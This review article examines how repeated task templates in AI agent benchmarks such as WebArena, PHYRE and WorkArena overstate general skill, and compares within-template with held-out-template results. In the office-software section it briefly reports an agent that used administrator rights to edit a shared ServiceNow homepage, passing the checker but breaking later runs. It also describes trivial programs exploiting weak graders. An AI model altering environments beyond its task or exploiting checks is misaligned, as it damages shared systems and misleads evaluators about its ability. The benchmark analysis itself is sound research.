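# Repeated task templates and general skill in the evaluation of AI agents

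## What task templates are and what a success rate assumes

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts on something outside itself. It takes an action, such as clicking a link, running a command or moving a robot arm, then observes the result and chooses its next action. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, contrast a language model, which can explain how to book a flight, with an agent, which goes to the airline's site, fills in the forms and completes the purchase. An agent is autonomous to the extent that it works without a person supervising each step. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system counts as more agentic when its environment is more complex, when its instructions leave the method open, and when the language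 model controls the order of the steps.

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a method for checking whether the agent completed each one. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of tasks completed. Many benchmarks have hundreds of tasks but far fewer kinds of task, because their designers write templates. A template is a task with blanks, such as "send {amount} to {person}", and each way of filling the blanks gives one instance. An agent with one good procedure for a template may therefore succeed on every instance. People who design and read these tests disagree about how much they can infer from such successes about the agent's ability to do other work.

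The tasks in *WebArena*, a widely used test of web agents, come from templates. To create it, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and told annotators to write requests that users of those sites might make. One request was to create a Reddit account identical to the user's GitLab account. The annotators then replaced the changeable parts with variables, which gave the template "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one". Filling the blanks with Reddit and GitLab restores the original request, while filling them with GitLab and OneStopShopping, the online shop, gives a second task. The 241 templates produced 812 tasks, a little over three each on average.

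### Why designers use templates

The most obvious reason to use templates is that they save work. Writing a task by hand, setting up its environment and confirming that it has a solution all take time, and a template spreads that work over many instances. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone on which agents operate apps, has 416 templates, which produce more than 27,000 distinct instances, not counting those from templates whose blanks accept a continuous range of numbers. Its software varies the wording of the request, the values in the blanks and the state of the apps, such as which contacts or past orders are on the phone.

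Templates also make automatic checking easier, since the checker can use the same values as the task. For "send {amount} to {person}", a short program can check whether that person received that amount. WebArena similarly checks tasks that change a site by using a program to read the site's database or the resulting page and compare it with the intended outcome, so agents can get credit for reaching the goal by different routes.

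If a benchmark's tasks and answers are public, a language model may have been trained on them, and a memorised answer looks the same as a computed one. Filling a task template with new values, such as a different amount and person, protects against this because the memorised answer is then wrong.

Finally, instances let a designer measure one ability repeatedly. Nine successes in ten attempts at the same form are better evidence of ability than one success, which may be luck. Some generators can also raise the difficulty while keeping the form, which a fixed list of questions can't do on demand. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, agents write a small program from easy examples of a puzzle, and the program must then solve the hardest level of the same puzzle without further changes.

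### What the success rate takes for granted

A success rate can describe performance on the particular questions in a benchmark or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats test questions as draws from a larger, unseen population.

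If an agent completes 60% of WebArena's 812 tasks, its accuracy on the benchmark is 60%, regardless of how many tasks share a template. Templates matter when a reader uses that 60% to estimate success on other tasks, which could be new instances of the same 241 templates or anything else people ask agents to do on the web. A templated benchmark represents new instances of its own templates much better than it represents web tasks in general. Its score can overestimate general capability in four ways.

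**Large templates dominate the average.** Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 55 come from one template and five from each of nine others. If an agent solves only the 55 tasks from the large template, its task average, which counts every task equally, is 55%. Its template average, which is the mean of the ten templates' success rates, is 10%. Designers can avoid the problem by making the templates equal in size. *SCOPER* (2026), a test of planning for robots in simulated homes, aims for ten instances per base template in each of its two simulators. Weighting matters in *SCOPER* because every model's success rate varies widely from template to template.

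**Similar tasks are mistaken for independent evidence.** When one procedure decides the outcome of fifty task instances, they succeed or fail together, so the fifty results carry little more information than one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *AGIBenchmark*. They ran 15 models on 24 base tasks under several conditions, and they warn that the resulting 1,080 episodes are "not 1,080 independent problems".

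Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks to estimate how much adding tasks improves the reliability of model rankings. They found that even an unlimited supply of similarly constructed tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit in their data came mostly from scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its progress. Each benchmark had been run with only two or three scaffolds, and adding tasks cannot make up for that. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The study is about rankings and did not isolate the effect of templates, but the same arithmetic applies to them, because adding tasks of one kind averages out the peculiarities of individual tasks but not the effects of what they have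 in common.

**One fixed procedure solves every instance.** The extreme case is a procedure that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, in which an agent plays a customer-service representative. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the checker marks the task as solved if the database is unchanged. A program that returns an empty reply passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, against 35% for an agent running on GPT-4o. The benchmark lacked what they call task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The same problem arises with procedures that do more. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table could in principle score 100%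 on many agent benchmarks, and that STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, ranked first because of hand-written routines for the kinds of task in it.

**Developers tune agents to the forms of task they have seen.** A developer reads the failures, rewrites the prompt, adds a tool and runs the test again. After some rounds, the agent handles those forms of task better than others, even if it has stored no answers. *SCOPER* guards against part of this by keeping development tasks and test tasks separate. But both sets come from the same base templates, so most of its score is a within-template test, which uses new instances of templates that the agent trained on or its developer saw. The exception is a group of 200 composite tasks, each joining two or three simpler ones, because the development set had no composites.

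*VeRO* (2026), in which one AI agent revises the code of another, shows that tuning can improve an agent on one kind of task and worsen it on another. One revision improved the target agent by 5.75% on GAIA, a set of questions that often need several steps of research, but worsened it by 17.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The revising agent had added an elaborate verification tool, which helped with chains of reasoning but interfered with simple lookups. The size of the loss may not be typical, because this is a single revision and the two benchmarks differ in more than their task templates.

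### Kinds of new task

Designers often say that they test agents on "unseen tasks", which can mean several things for a template such as "book the cheapest flight from {city} to {city} on {date}".

The smallest change to a task is to its values, such as the cities or date in a flight booking. Success with different values shows that the agent reads the request and has not memorised an answer, though the sequence of clicks may be the same every time. A larger change keeps the request but alters the starting state. For example, the cheapest flight has sold out, or a half-finished booking is already open. A recorded sequence of clicks would then fail, so the agent has to respond to what is on the screen.

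When an agent is given the same goal on a new interface, it has to reach that goal by different steps. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent trained only on the website of Delta, a full-service airline, that must then book a flight on the site of Frontier, a budget airline with different prices, seat selection and payment steps. Success on Frontier's site supports the claim that the agent can book flights, whereas success on Delta's site alone supports only the claim that it can use that site.

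A new template changes the goal itself, for instance to cancelling one leg of a journey and claiming the refund. A held-out template test uses only templates that neither the agent nor its developer has seen. Such templates can vary greatly in how new they are. *AgentLTL* (2026), which measures whether agents follow required orders of tool calls, is unusual in grading their novelty. Four of its 12 test templates are longer versions of training templates, and seven recombine patterns from the training set, such as branches and loops. Only one depends on a pattern and tools that none of the 15 training templates contain. An average over the 12 would therefore mostly measure how well agents handle longer templates and recombined patterns.

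*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* reports separate scores for the hardest instances of 13 puzzle types used in training and for ten types not used in training. The gap between scores on familiar and new tasks can be large. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that models with near-perfect scores on a customer-service benchmark scored much lower on new tasks with more varied combinations of tools, though the researchers had also deliberately made those tasks harder.

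A new domain changes nearly everything at once, as when an agent developed for websites has to control a robot or play an unfamiliar game. Even a little tailoring to the new domain undermines the claim that the agent's skill is general. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) therefore runs each version of its agent unchanged in every environment. It also describes Exgentic, an earlier comparison that connected five agent designs to six benchmarks without customising how they solved the tasks in any of them.

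### Four levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a rule for benchmark designers: the more general the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure, the more its held-out tasks should differ from the tasks available during development. They distinguished four levels of generality and counted how many of 17 agent benchmarks held out what their level required.

| Level | What the benchmark claims to measure | What designers must hold out | Benchmarks that did so, 2024 |
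|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school mathematics problems | More samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after the site changes its layout | Samples of a different kind | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
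| General-purpose | Tasks across domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Mind2Web was the only domain-general benchmark that passed. Its designers kept two broad categories of website, information and services, out of the training data. ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, failed even though it had a held-out set. Its test used rooms that the agent had not seen, but the same six types of task as in training. For the survey, Kapoor and colleagues had to guess how general an ability many benchmarks were meant to measure, because the papers did not say.

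Those figures describe the benchmarks of mid-2024. The closest later count, in the 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that examined τ-bench, uses a weaker criterion. It found that three of ten popular agent benchmarks had some measure against contamination, meaning the leak of test material into training. SWE-Lancer and BIRD kept private test sets, and MLE-bench ran experiments to detect leaks. A private test set can still consist of new instances of familiar templates, so at most three of the ten would meet the stricter standard through such measures. Even the weaker count is debatable, because it leaves out GAIA, for which Kapoor and colleagues had recorded a held-out set of 300 questions.

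### How far a procedure reaches

A reusable procedure is still a skill. Someone who has learned long division has one method that works for endless pairs of numbers. An agent that can send any amount to any person, every time, has a skill too, and a company whose work consists of such transfers may need nothing more. Kapoor and colleagues similarly consider an agent that programs well in Python but cannot program in any other language. They say that whether this is a problem depends entirely on what the agent is for. The dispute is over how far a procedure generalizes beyond the tasks that produced it.

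Whether specialising in a single task improves performance seems to depend on the method. *ST-Bench* (2026) compares systems that automatically design workflows, which are fixed arrangements of steps for several cooperating agents. Each system produced workflows for single scientific tasks and also a workflow for a whole category of related tasks. For GPTSwarm and MetaAgent, the category workflow did about as well as the specialised ones or better, including on related tasks outside its training. AFlow and AutoAgents did much better with specialised workflows.

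Counting templates doesn't show how general an agent's skill is either, because a template fixes the wording of a task but not the steps that solve it. Zhou and colleagues observe that two instances of one WebArena template can need quite different steps. Opening an account on a forum, for example, can differ from opening one at a shop. Conversely, "Post a greeting to {forum}" and "post a question to {forum}" would be two templates, but an agent that had learned one could use the same routine for the other. The stronger claim, which researchers call transfer, is that an agent succeeds on tasks whose solution differs from any procedure it learned earlier. To establish this, they have to compare the solutions as well as the wording of the tasks.

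## Physics puzzles and office software with some templates held out of training

An agent that has learned only a set of procedures should do well on new instances of the templates it trained on and badly on templates it hasn't seen. Researchers can test for this by keeping some templates out of training and comparing the agent's scores on the two groups. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* for programs that turn English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. These programs aren't agents, because they give one answer and never act on anything, but their simplicity makes it easy to see what each test measures.

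### Stored queries with blanks

A dataset for this task pairs each question with the correct query. The usual way to divide it, which Finegan-Dollak and colleagues call the question split, only ensures that no question-query pair appears in both training and test. "What states border Texas" can be in the training set and "what states border Massachusetts" in the test set, although their queries differ only in the name of the state. Their alternative, the query split, replaces names and numbers with variables and treats queries that then look identical as one. It puts each resulting query and all its questions into just one of the training, development and test sets. A query with variables is a template, so the question split largely tests performance within templates, while the query split tests it on held-out templates.

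They built a baseline that cannot compose a query, to show how little the question split can require. It keeps a list of the templates from the training set. For each new question, a small neural network picks one template from the list and marks the words that belong in its blanks. The baseline scores zero on the query split by construction, because the right template is never on the list. The table gives its score on each split alongside the best score from five neural systems.

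| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Baseline, question split | Baseline, query split | Best neural system, question split | Best neural system, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80% | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57% | 0% | 71% | 40% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
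| Scholar (academic papers) | 4.2 | 52% | 0% | 59% | 6% |

On Advising, the baseline beat every system that could in principle write a new query. Those systems also did a good deal of retrieval. One of them, a network that can copy words from the question, gave 705 answers on the query split of Advising. Of these, 675 matched another query in the dataset except for the names, and five were correct. The same network wrote new queries more often on Scholar, where 204 of its 315 answers matched no other query in the dataset, but only 17 of the 315 were correct.

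Repetition in the data doesn't explain all the failures. The neural systems did badly on both splits of two small datasets about films and local businesses, where few questions share a query. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues still see value in the question split, because coping with different phrasings is the ability that matters if a dataset covers everything users will ask. They recommend reporting both scores.

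The last experiment by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues shows that the boundary of a template depends on the notation. They repeated the comparison with logical forms, another way of writing queries, and the choice of split made little difference. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query but have two logical forms. They suggest that logical forms encourage a model to learn how to combine parts because they are closer to the wording of the question. But a split by logical form can also put one of these two questions in training and the other in the test, which may explain the result without any such learning.

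### PHYRE and its two tests

Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) built the same comparison into *PHYRE*, a benchmark of physics puzzles. Each puzzle is a flat, simulated world of balls and bars under gravity, with a goal such as making a green ball touch a blue wall for at least three seconds. The agent makes a single move by choosing the position and size of an extra ball, and then the simulation runs. If the move fails, the world resets and the agent can try again, up to 100 times. In a harder tier, the agent places two balls at once.

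Each tier of PHYRE has 25 templates, and each template produces 100 puzzles with objects of different sizes, positions and orientations. Besides a within-template test, PHYRE has a cross-template test, in which all the test puzzles come from templates absent from training. The physics is the same in every puzzle, unlike in games where the rules are new.

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to reward agents that need few attempts. Their score, called AUCCESS, starts from s_k, the percentage of puzzles that the agent solves within k attempts, and takes a weighted average over k from 1 to 100:

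AUCCESS = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k, where w_k = log(k + 1) − log(k)

The weights shrink as k grows. The first attempt carries 15% of the total weight, and the first ten carry about half. An agent that solved every puzzle on its first attempt would score 100, while one that solved every puzzle on its tenth would score about 50.

The main agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), is a neural network that takes a picture of the starting scene and a proposed move, and estimates whether the move will work. It was trained on the results of 100,000 random moves per puzzle. At test time it ranks 10,000 possible moves and tries the most promising first. The table gives AUCCESS scores for this agent and some others, averaged over ten splits of the puzzles into training and test sets. The last row comes from a survey, *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023).

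| Agent | One ball, within templates | One ball, across templates | Two balls, within templates | Two balls, across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Memorised list of moves | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| DQN that keeps learning during the test | no gain | 56.2 | no gain | 39.6 |
| Best later result by 2023 | 86 | 56 | 77 | 24 |

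On new templates, the DQN lost more than half of its score in the one-ball tier and about two thirds in the two-ball tier. Random moves scored almost the same on new templates as on familiar ones, so the new templates were not much harder on average. The DQN still scored well above chance on them. If we measure what it learned by its advantage over random moves, 37% carried over to new one-ball templates and 32% to new two-ball templates.

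The memorisation agent tries a fixed list of moves, starting with those that solved the most training puzzles. For new templates it uses a single ranking, which beats chance slightly because some moves are useful in many scenes. In the within-template test it has a separate ranking for each template and is told which template it faces, yet it scores far below chance. This result is strange, because a ranking made from the right template should do at least as well as guessing, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't explain it. The low score is therefore weak evidence that fixed moves fail.

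The design of the puzzles is better evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to avoid templates in which a single move would solve almost every puzzle, and they sampled a million moves to see how many puzzles in a template each one could solve. Puzzles from the same template generally share a strategy, such as knocking a ball off a ledge, but the exact move has to fit the scene, though some puzzles do share solutions. The DQN's high within-template score therefore reflects skill at adjusting a strategy to a picture, though much of that skill applies only to strategies it has practised.

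The DQN that keeps learning updates its network after each test puzzle. This raises its score on new templates by 16 to 19 points, but after a few puzzles those templates are no longer new to it. Its score therefore reflects both how well it first handles an unfamiliar template and how quickly it learns from it. The same is true of agents that save notes from one task to the next.

Melnik and colleagues found two-ball scores for only one later system, which improved on the DQN by nine points within templates but by less than one across them. In the one-ball tier, the best later system scored 56 across templates, and the runner-up scored 42. The best score is far above the ordinary DQN's, but no better than that of the 2019 version that learned during the test.

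Melnik and colleagues also describe Phy-Q, a benchmark based on the game Angry Birds, in which the agent fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It has 75 templates covering 15 physical scenarios, again with 100 tasks per template. Its broad test uses new templates from the same scenario, so the agent has already met the relevant physical idea in other arrangements. The designers also tested people, and scaled the results so that random play scores 0 and the average person scores 100. No agent in the survey scored above 14. Because people could solve the tasks, the low scores are probably not due to unreasonable tasks.

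### Office software with new goals and new tasks

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) applied both tests to language-model agents that use websites, on two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ consists of small single-page tasks, such as picking a date. In WorkArena, the agent files incident reports, filters lists and orders laptops in ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office work. Each task works like a template, and a random seed supplies the details. The researchers call each combination of task and seed a goal. They measured reliability on held-out goals, which are new instances of the training tasks, and transfer on held-out tasks, which do not appear in training. They trained on 24 WorkArena tasks and held out seven, and they trained on 99 MiniWoB++ tasks and held out 23.

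The training had two stages. In the first, supervised training, Llama 3.3 70B attempted the training tasks, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate its successful attempts. In the second, reinforcement learning, the smaller model attempted tasks itself, and the training made its actions more likely when an attempt went better than the average of its group of attempts.

| Model | MiniWoB++, held-out goals | MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | WorkArena, held-out goals | WorkArena, held-out tasks |
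|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| After supervised training | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Large model (the teacher) | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 70.5% | 70.4% | 52.5% | 70.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to transfer to held-out tasks. On MiniWoB++ the small model gained 37.7 points on held-out goals and 26.9 on held-out tasks, or 71% as much. On WorkArena it gained 27.1 and 24.6 points, or 91% as much. For a second pair of models, from the Qwen 2.5 family, the corresponding figures were 76% on MiniWoB++ and 55% on WorkArena.

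The WorkArena figures look less impressive because six of the seven held-out tasks, judging by their names, closely resemble training tasks. The agent is tested on filtering the list of incidents after training on filtering five other lists, and on sorting the list of assets after training on sorting five others. It also has to order an Apple Watch and a developer's laptop after practising orders for iPads, a MacBook and several other laptops. The exception is impersonation, in which the agent has to act as another user. For most of the new templates, the agent may therefore only need to slightly adapt a procedure it has practised.

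The held-out tasks also seem easier for capable models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received none of this training, scored 17.5 points higher on them than on the held-out goals, and Vattikonda and colleagues warn that this complicates the comparison. It is fairer to compare the small model with its teacher. After training, the small model almost matched the teacher on held-out goals (35.4% against 36.0%) but trailed it by 15 points on held-out tasks, so by this measure a good part of the skill did not transfer.

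Reinforcement learning seems to have transferred less well than imitation. It added 12.0 points on held-out goals and 6.6 on held-out tasks in MiniWoB++, and 7.0 and 2.4 points in WorkArena. For the Qwen models, which practised with a simpler method that learns only from their own successes, the second-stage gains were 8.0 against 5.0 points and 7.5 against 4.0. Each difference is small relative to the error margins, but the gain was larger on held-out goals in all four comparisons.

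Agents can also learn tricks through practice that work only in one environment. The agents had administrator rights on ServiceNow, and during a hardware-ordering task, one of them edited the ServiceNow homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The checker accepted the result, but the change persisted, and later agents failed because the page looked different.

### Training on some websites and testing on others

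A held-out task on ServiceNow still has the same menus and forms as the training tasks. Work from 2026 makes a larger change by training agents on one set of websites and testing them on others.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run locally, on the six sites of WebArena. Gemini 3 Pro generated 3,000 tasks on these sites and attempted them, and a judge also based on Gemini 3 Pro kept 2,322 successful attempts for Qwen3.5-9B to imitate. Lù and Reddy then tested the trained model on WebArena's own tasks, which were not in the training data, and on four other benchmarks. Because the starting scores differ so much, the last column of the table gives the gain as a share of the model's failures before training.

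| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (same sites) | 31.0% | 41.5% | 10.5 | 15% |
| WorkArena | 33.3% | 51.5% | 18.2 | 27% |
| WorkArena++ (longer office tasks) | 2.2% | 9.7% | 7.5 | 8% |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5% | 33.9% | 5.4 | 8% |
| MiniWoB | 63.2% | 69.0% | 5.8 | 16% |

The model improved more on WorkArena than on the sites where it trained. Lù and Reddy hypothesize that the six sites cover the basic operations of web use, such as filling in forms, reading tables and searching, and that these operations recur elsewhere. VisualWebArena is a weaker test than the others because, like WebArena, it includes a shop and a forum.

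The results for each kind of WorkArena task suggest a narrower explanation. The trained model succeeded in 60 more of the 330 attempts than the untrained one. Ordering items from a catalogue accounted for 35 of these, with the success rate rising from 57.8% to 96.7%. Ordering has much in common with using an online shop, and Lù and Reddy note that WorkArena resembles WebArena in structure, though not in appearance. Success at filtering lists stayed at 1.7%. Across all tasks except ordering, the success rate rose by about ten percentage points, which is still substantial for software absent from training.

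In a smaller version of the model, with about four billion parameters, the whole gain came from the ordering tasks. The model completed 42 more orders than before, but its total of completed tasks rose by only 37 because it did slightly worse on the other tasks combined. The average gain of 11.2 points therefore came from one procedure that transferred very well, while several others did not transfer.

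*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) used much more varied tasks. The team assembled 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 real websites from ten existing collections, and had GPT-4o break some of the larger tasks into simpler ones. The test has 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and the team removed every training task that used one of those websites. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, another small model, from 26.2% to 42.9% on these unfamiliar websites. Calculating what share of the learning transferred would also require the gain on familiar websites.

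WebGym separates training tasks from test tasks by website, so the same form of task can appear in both. Looking up a product code on one retailer's site may be much like looking up a price on another's. This makes it mainly a test of new interfaces, and a demanding one because there are so many. Some of the improvement comes from habits that would help anywhere. Before training, the model often repeated a click that had no effect, and Bai and colleagues removed such steps from the attempts it learned from. They also had the model write down what it needed to remember at each step. Reinforcement learning helped much less without these notes.

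Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (*Weblica*, 2026) likewise trained models on thousands of web environments, some replayed from saved copies of real sites and others written by a language model. Their best model beat openly available models of similar size on several web benchmarks. Such results suggest that varied training produces useful web skills, but comparisons with other models cannot separate the effect of variety from the effects of other differences in training.

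### Noise, difficulty and earlier exposure

A test with few held-out templates gives noisy results, however many instances each template has. In PHYRE's one-ball tier, the DQN's score ranged from 76 to 80 across the ten splits of the within-template test. In the cross-template test it ranged from 19 to 46, depending on which templates were held out. A researcher using only one cross-template split could have reported almost no transfer or a good deal of it. The problem is worse on WorkArena, where each of the seven held-out tasks accounts for 14 points of the score. Vattikonda and colleagues give a margin of 5.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about what 70 independent attempts would produce, but the 70 test goals come from only seven tasks. WebGym largely avoids this problem for claims about new websites because it includes 1,167 websites.

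Part of the variation comes from difficulty. Random moves also did worst in the two PHYRE divisions with the lowest DQN scores, so the held-out templates there were harder. This can make a drop in score look like a failure to generalize, just as WorkArena's easier held-out tasks can make transfer look better than it was. Averaging over many divisions helps, as does comparing with a baseline that did not train on the tasks, such as random moves in PHYRE or people in Phy-Q. No single comparison is decisive, because difficulty depends on who is attempting the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on WorkArena's held-out tasks than on the training tasks, while the small Llama model, before its training, scored slightly lower on them.

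Knowing whether a template is new to an agent has also become harder. The DQN learned to solve PHYRE's puzzles from data that its designers had chosen, so they knew which templates the data included. Web agents start from a language model that its developer has already trained on a vast amount of material. Bai and colleagues report that the Qwen3 models had been trained on data from web environments, in the same prompt format that the team first used for its agent. WebGym's training did not include the test websites, but nobody outside the developer can be sure that the model's earlier training didn't include them.

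Comparing a model's scores before and after training partly controls for earlier exposure, which affects both scores, but it doesn't settle what the training did. Qwen3.5-9B could have gained the 18.2 points because it had seen ServiceNow during its original training and practice on WebArena helped it use what it already knew about office software. It could also have gained them without having seen ServiceNow, by carrying over skills from shops and forums.

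*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of physics environments that includes PHYRE, uses no training set. Without training templates to separate from test templates, the distinction between PHYRE's two tests no longer applies. Xu and colleagues gave 1,000 PHYRE puzzles to 17 pretrained models that can read images, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They limited the possible moves to 25 positions and five ball sizes, and showed the models their earlier failures. A high score could come from physical reasoning or from earlier training on PHYRE puzzles, which have been public since 2019. A low score is easier to interpret because earlier exposure should only help, although the 125 possible moves may leave out the precise placement that a puzzle needs. Xu and colleagues found that even the best models of 2025 had trouble turning what they could describe about physics into accurate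 actions.

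## WebArena and its 812 tasks from 241 templates

WebArena has no training tasks. Zhou and colleagues published all 812 tasks along with the checks used to grade them, so developers can study the same templates that determine their scores. Researchers can't separate an agent's results on familiar templates from its results on new ones, as Bakhtin and colleagues could with PHYRE. Researchers have instead looked at how an agent's successes are distributed across the 241 templates.

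Zhou and colleagues wrote the templates themselves. They chose the kinds of website by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories. Their guidelines excluded requests that take only one or two actions, so "click the science subreddit" was too simple but "post a greeting message on science subreddit" was acceptable. The guidelines also favoured unusual constraints over common requests, and the annotators could ask ChatGPT for ideas. The person who wrote a template also chose the values for its blanks by hand, so two instances can differ in more than a name or a number.

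### How the checks work

Some tasks ask for information, such as the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders. The checker compares the agent's reply with a reference answer by one of three rules. The strictest requires the reply to be identical to the reference. A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the reference, which suits questions with several correct parts. The third rule is for answers that can be phrased in many ways. It uses GPT-4 to judge whether the reply means the same as the reference, so "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" both pass.

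For tasks that change a site or end on a particular page, the checking program looks for keywords in the relevant content. In one task, the agent must ask on a forum whether a visitor needs a car in New York. The program opens the latest post and checks that it is in the "nyc" forum and contains the words "a car in NYC".

A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the correct reply to these is "N/A". Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, tested a program that always gives this reply. It passed 38 tasks, or 4.7% of the benchmark. τ-bench's airline tasks have the same weakness on a much larger scale.

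When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it correctly rejected 78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 55% of the feasible ones, and it scored 11.7% on the whole benchmark. Without that instruction, it rejected only 44% of the impossible tasks but scored 14.4% overall.

### GPT-4's results within templates

Zhou and colleagues also examined whether a model that solves one instance of a template solves the others. Their histogram includes only the 61 templates with at least one success by the GPT models. Of these, GPT-4 solved every instance of only four, and GPT-3.5 did not fully solve any. GPT-4 failed every instance of at least 180 templates, and the four it fully solved are less than 2% of all 241.

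In many of the 61 templates, the models solved only one instance. An agent with one good procedure per template would have had most of its successes in fully solved templates. The evidence in 2023 therefore gave little support to the worry that a few procedures accounted for most of the score.

Some of the unevenness comes from the tasks. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" are instances of the same template. Forking a project on GitLab means making one's own copy of it, which takes a few clicks for a single project like metaseq. To fork all of Facebook's projects, an agent has to find them all, copy each one and keep track of which remain. An agent that can do both has shown that it can do more than repeat a fixed sequence of clicks.

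The agent's inconsistency could also explain part of the pattern. An agent that succeeds half the time on equally difficult instances would leave most templates partly solved. Only repeated attempts at the same instance could distinguish inconsistency from differences in difficulty.

Five computer science students solved 78.2% of a sample with one task from each of 170 templates. Their score therefore weights templates equally, while GPT-4's 14.4% is an average over all 812 tasks. This difference can't explain the gap, because GPT-4 succeeded on tasks from at most 61 of the 241 templates, so its average with templates weighted equally was at most about 25%.

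### A score that counts capabilities

Patel and colleagues were concerned that a rising WebArena score might hide what had improved. An agent can gain tasks by learning to do something new or by becoming more consistent at what it could already do. They also noticed that some templates are paraphrases of each other. One asks for the minimum travel time by car between two locations, for example, and another for the estimated driving time between two cities. They therefore designed a capability score, which they computed in four steps:

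1. Compare the wording of the 241 templates with a sentence-similarity model, which rates how close two sentences are in meaning.
2. Take the templates one at a time. Add a template to an existing group if its similarity to any member exceeds 0.60, and otherwise start a new group. This produced 136 groups, which they call capabilities.
3. Disregard successes on tasks that the program with the constant "N/A" reply also passes.
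4. Give the agent one point for each group in which it solved at least one remaining task, and divide the total by 136.

If y_i is 1 when the agent solved task i and 0 when it failed, the last step amounts to:

capability score = (1/136) Σ_g max y_i, with the maximum taken over the non-trivial tasks i in group g

The team used this score to study whether a language model, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, could improve by training on its own output. Mixture A consisted of steps from the model's attempts at WebArena's tasks, after the researchers discarded attempts with detectable failures. Mixture C consisted of steps for tasks that the model invented for other websites. Mixture B combined A and C. The table also converts the published percentages into counts.

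| Agent | Tasks solved, of 812 | Task average | Capabilities, of 136 | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "N/A" reply | 38 | 4.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Original model | 58 | 7.1% | 21 | 15.4% |
| Trained on mixture A | 72 | 8.9% | 26 | 19.1% |
| Trained on mixture B | 76 | 9.4% | 26 | 19.1% |
| Trained on mixture C | 50 | 6.2% | 23 | 16.9% |

The model trained on mixture C solved eight fewer tasks than the original model but had two more capabilities, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. It retained fewer than half of the original model's 21 capabilities, so at least 13 of its 23 were new. One of these was forking a project, which no other agent in the comparison managed. But it also took about 3.9 times as many invalid actions as the model trained on mixture A. The models trained on mixtures A and B differed by four tasks solved and had the same number of capabilities.

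Mixtures A and B contain attempts at the same tasks as the test, though without the correct answers, so these gains are little evidence of how the agent would do on new templates. Mixture C is a better test of transfer because its tasks come from other websites. Its net gain of two capabilities is too small to show whether skills transfer, especially since a single lucky success is enough to count as a capability.

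The capability score measures breadth but not reliability. Suppose a benchmark has ten groups of five tasks. One agent solves a single task in every group, and another solves all five tasks in two groups. Both have a task average of 20%, but the first has a capability score of 100% and the second has 20%. Someone who needs an agent to do two jobs every day would prefer the second agent if it can do those two jobs.

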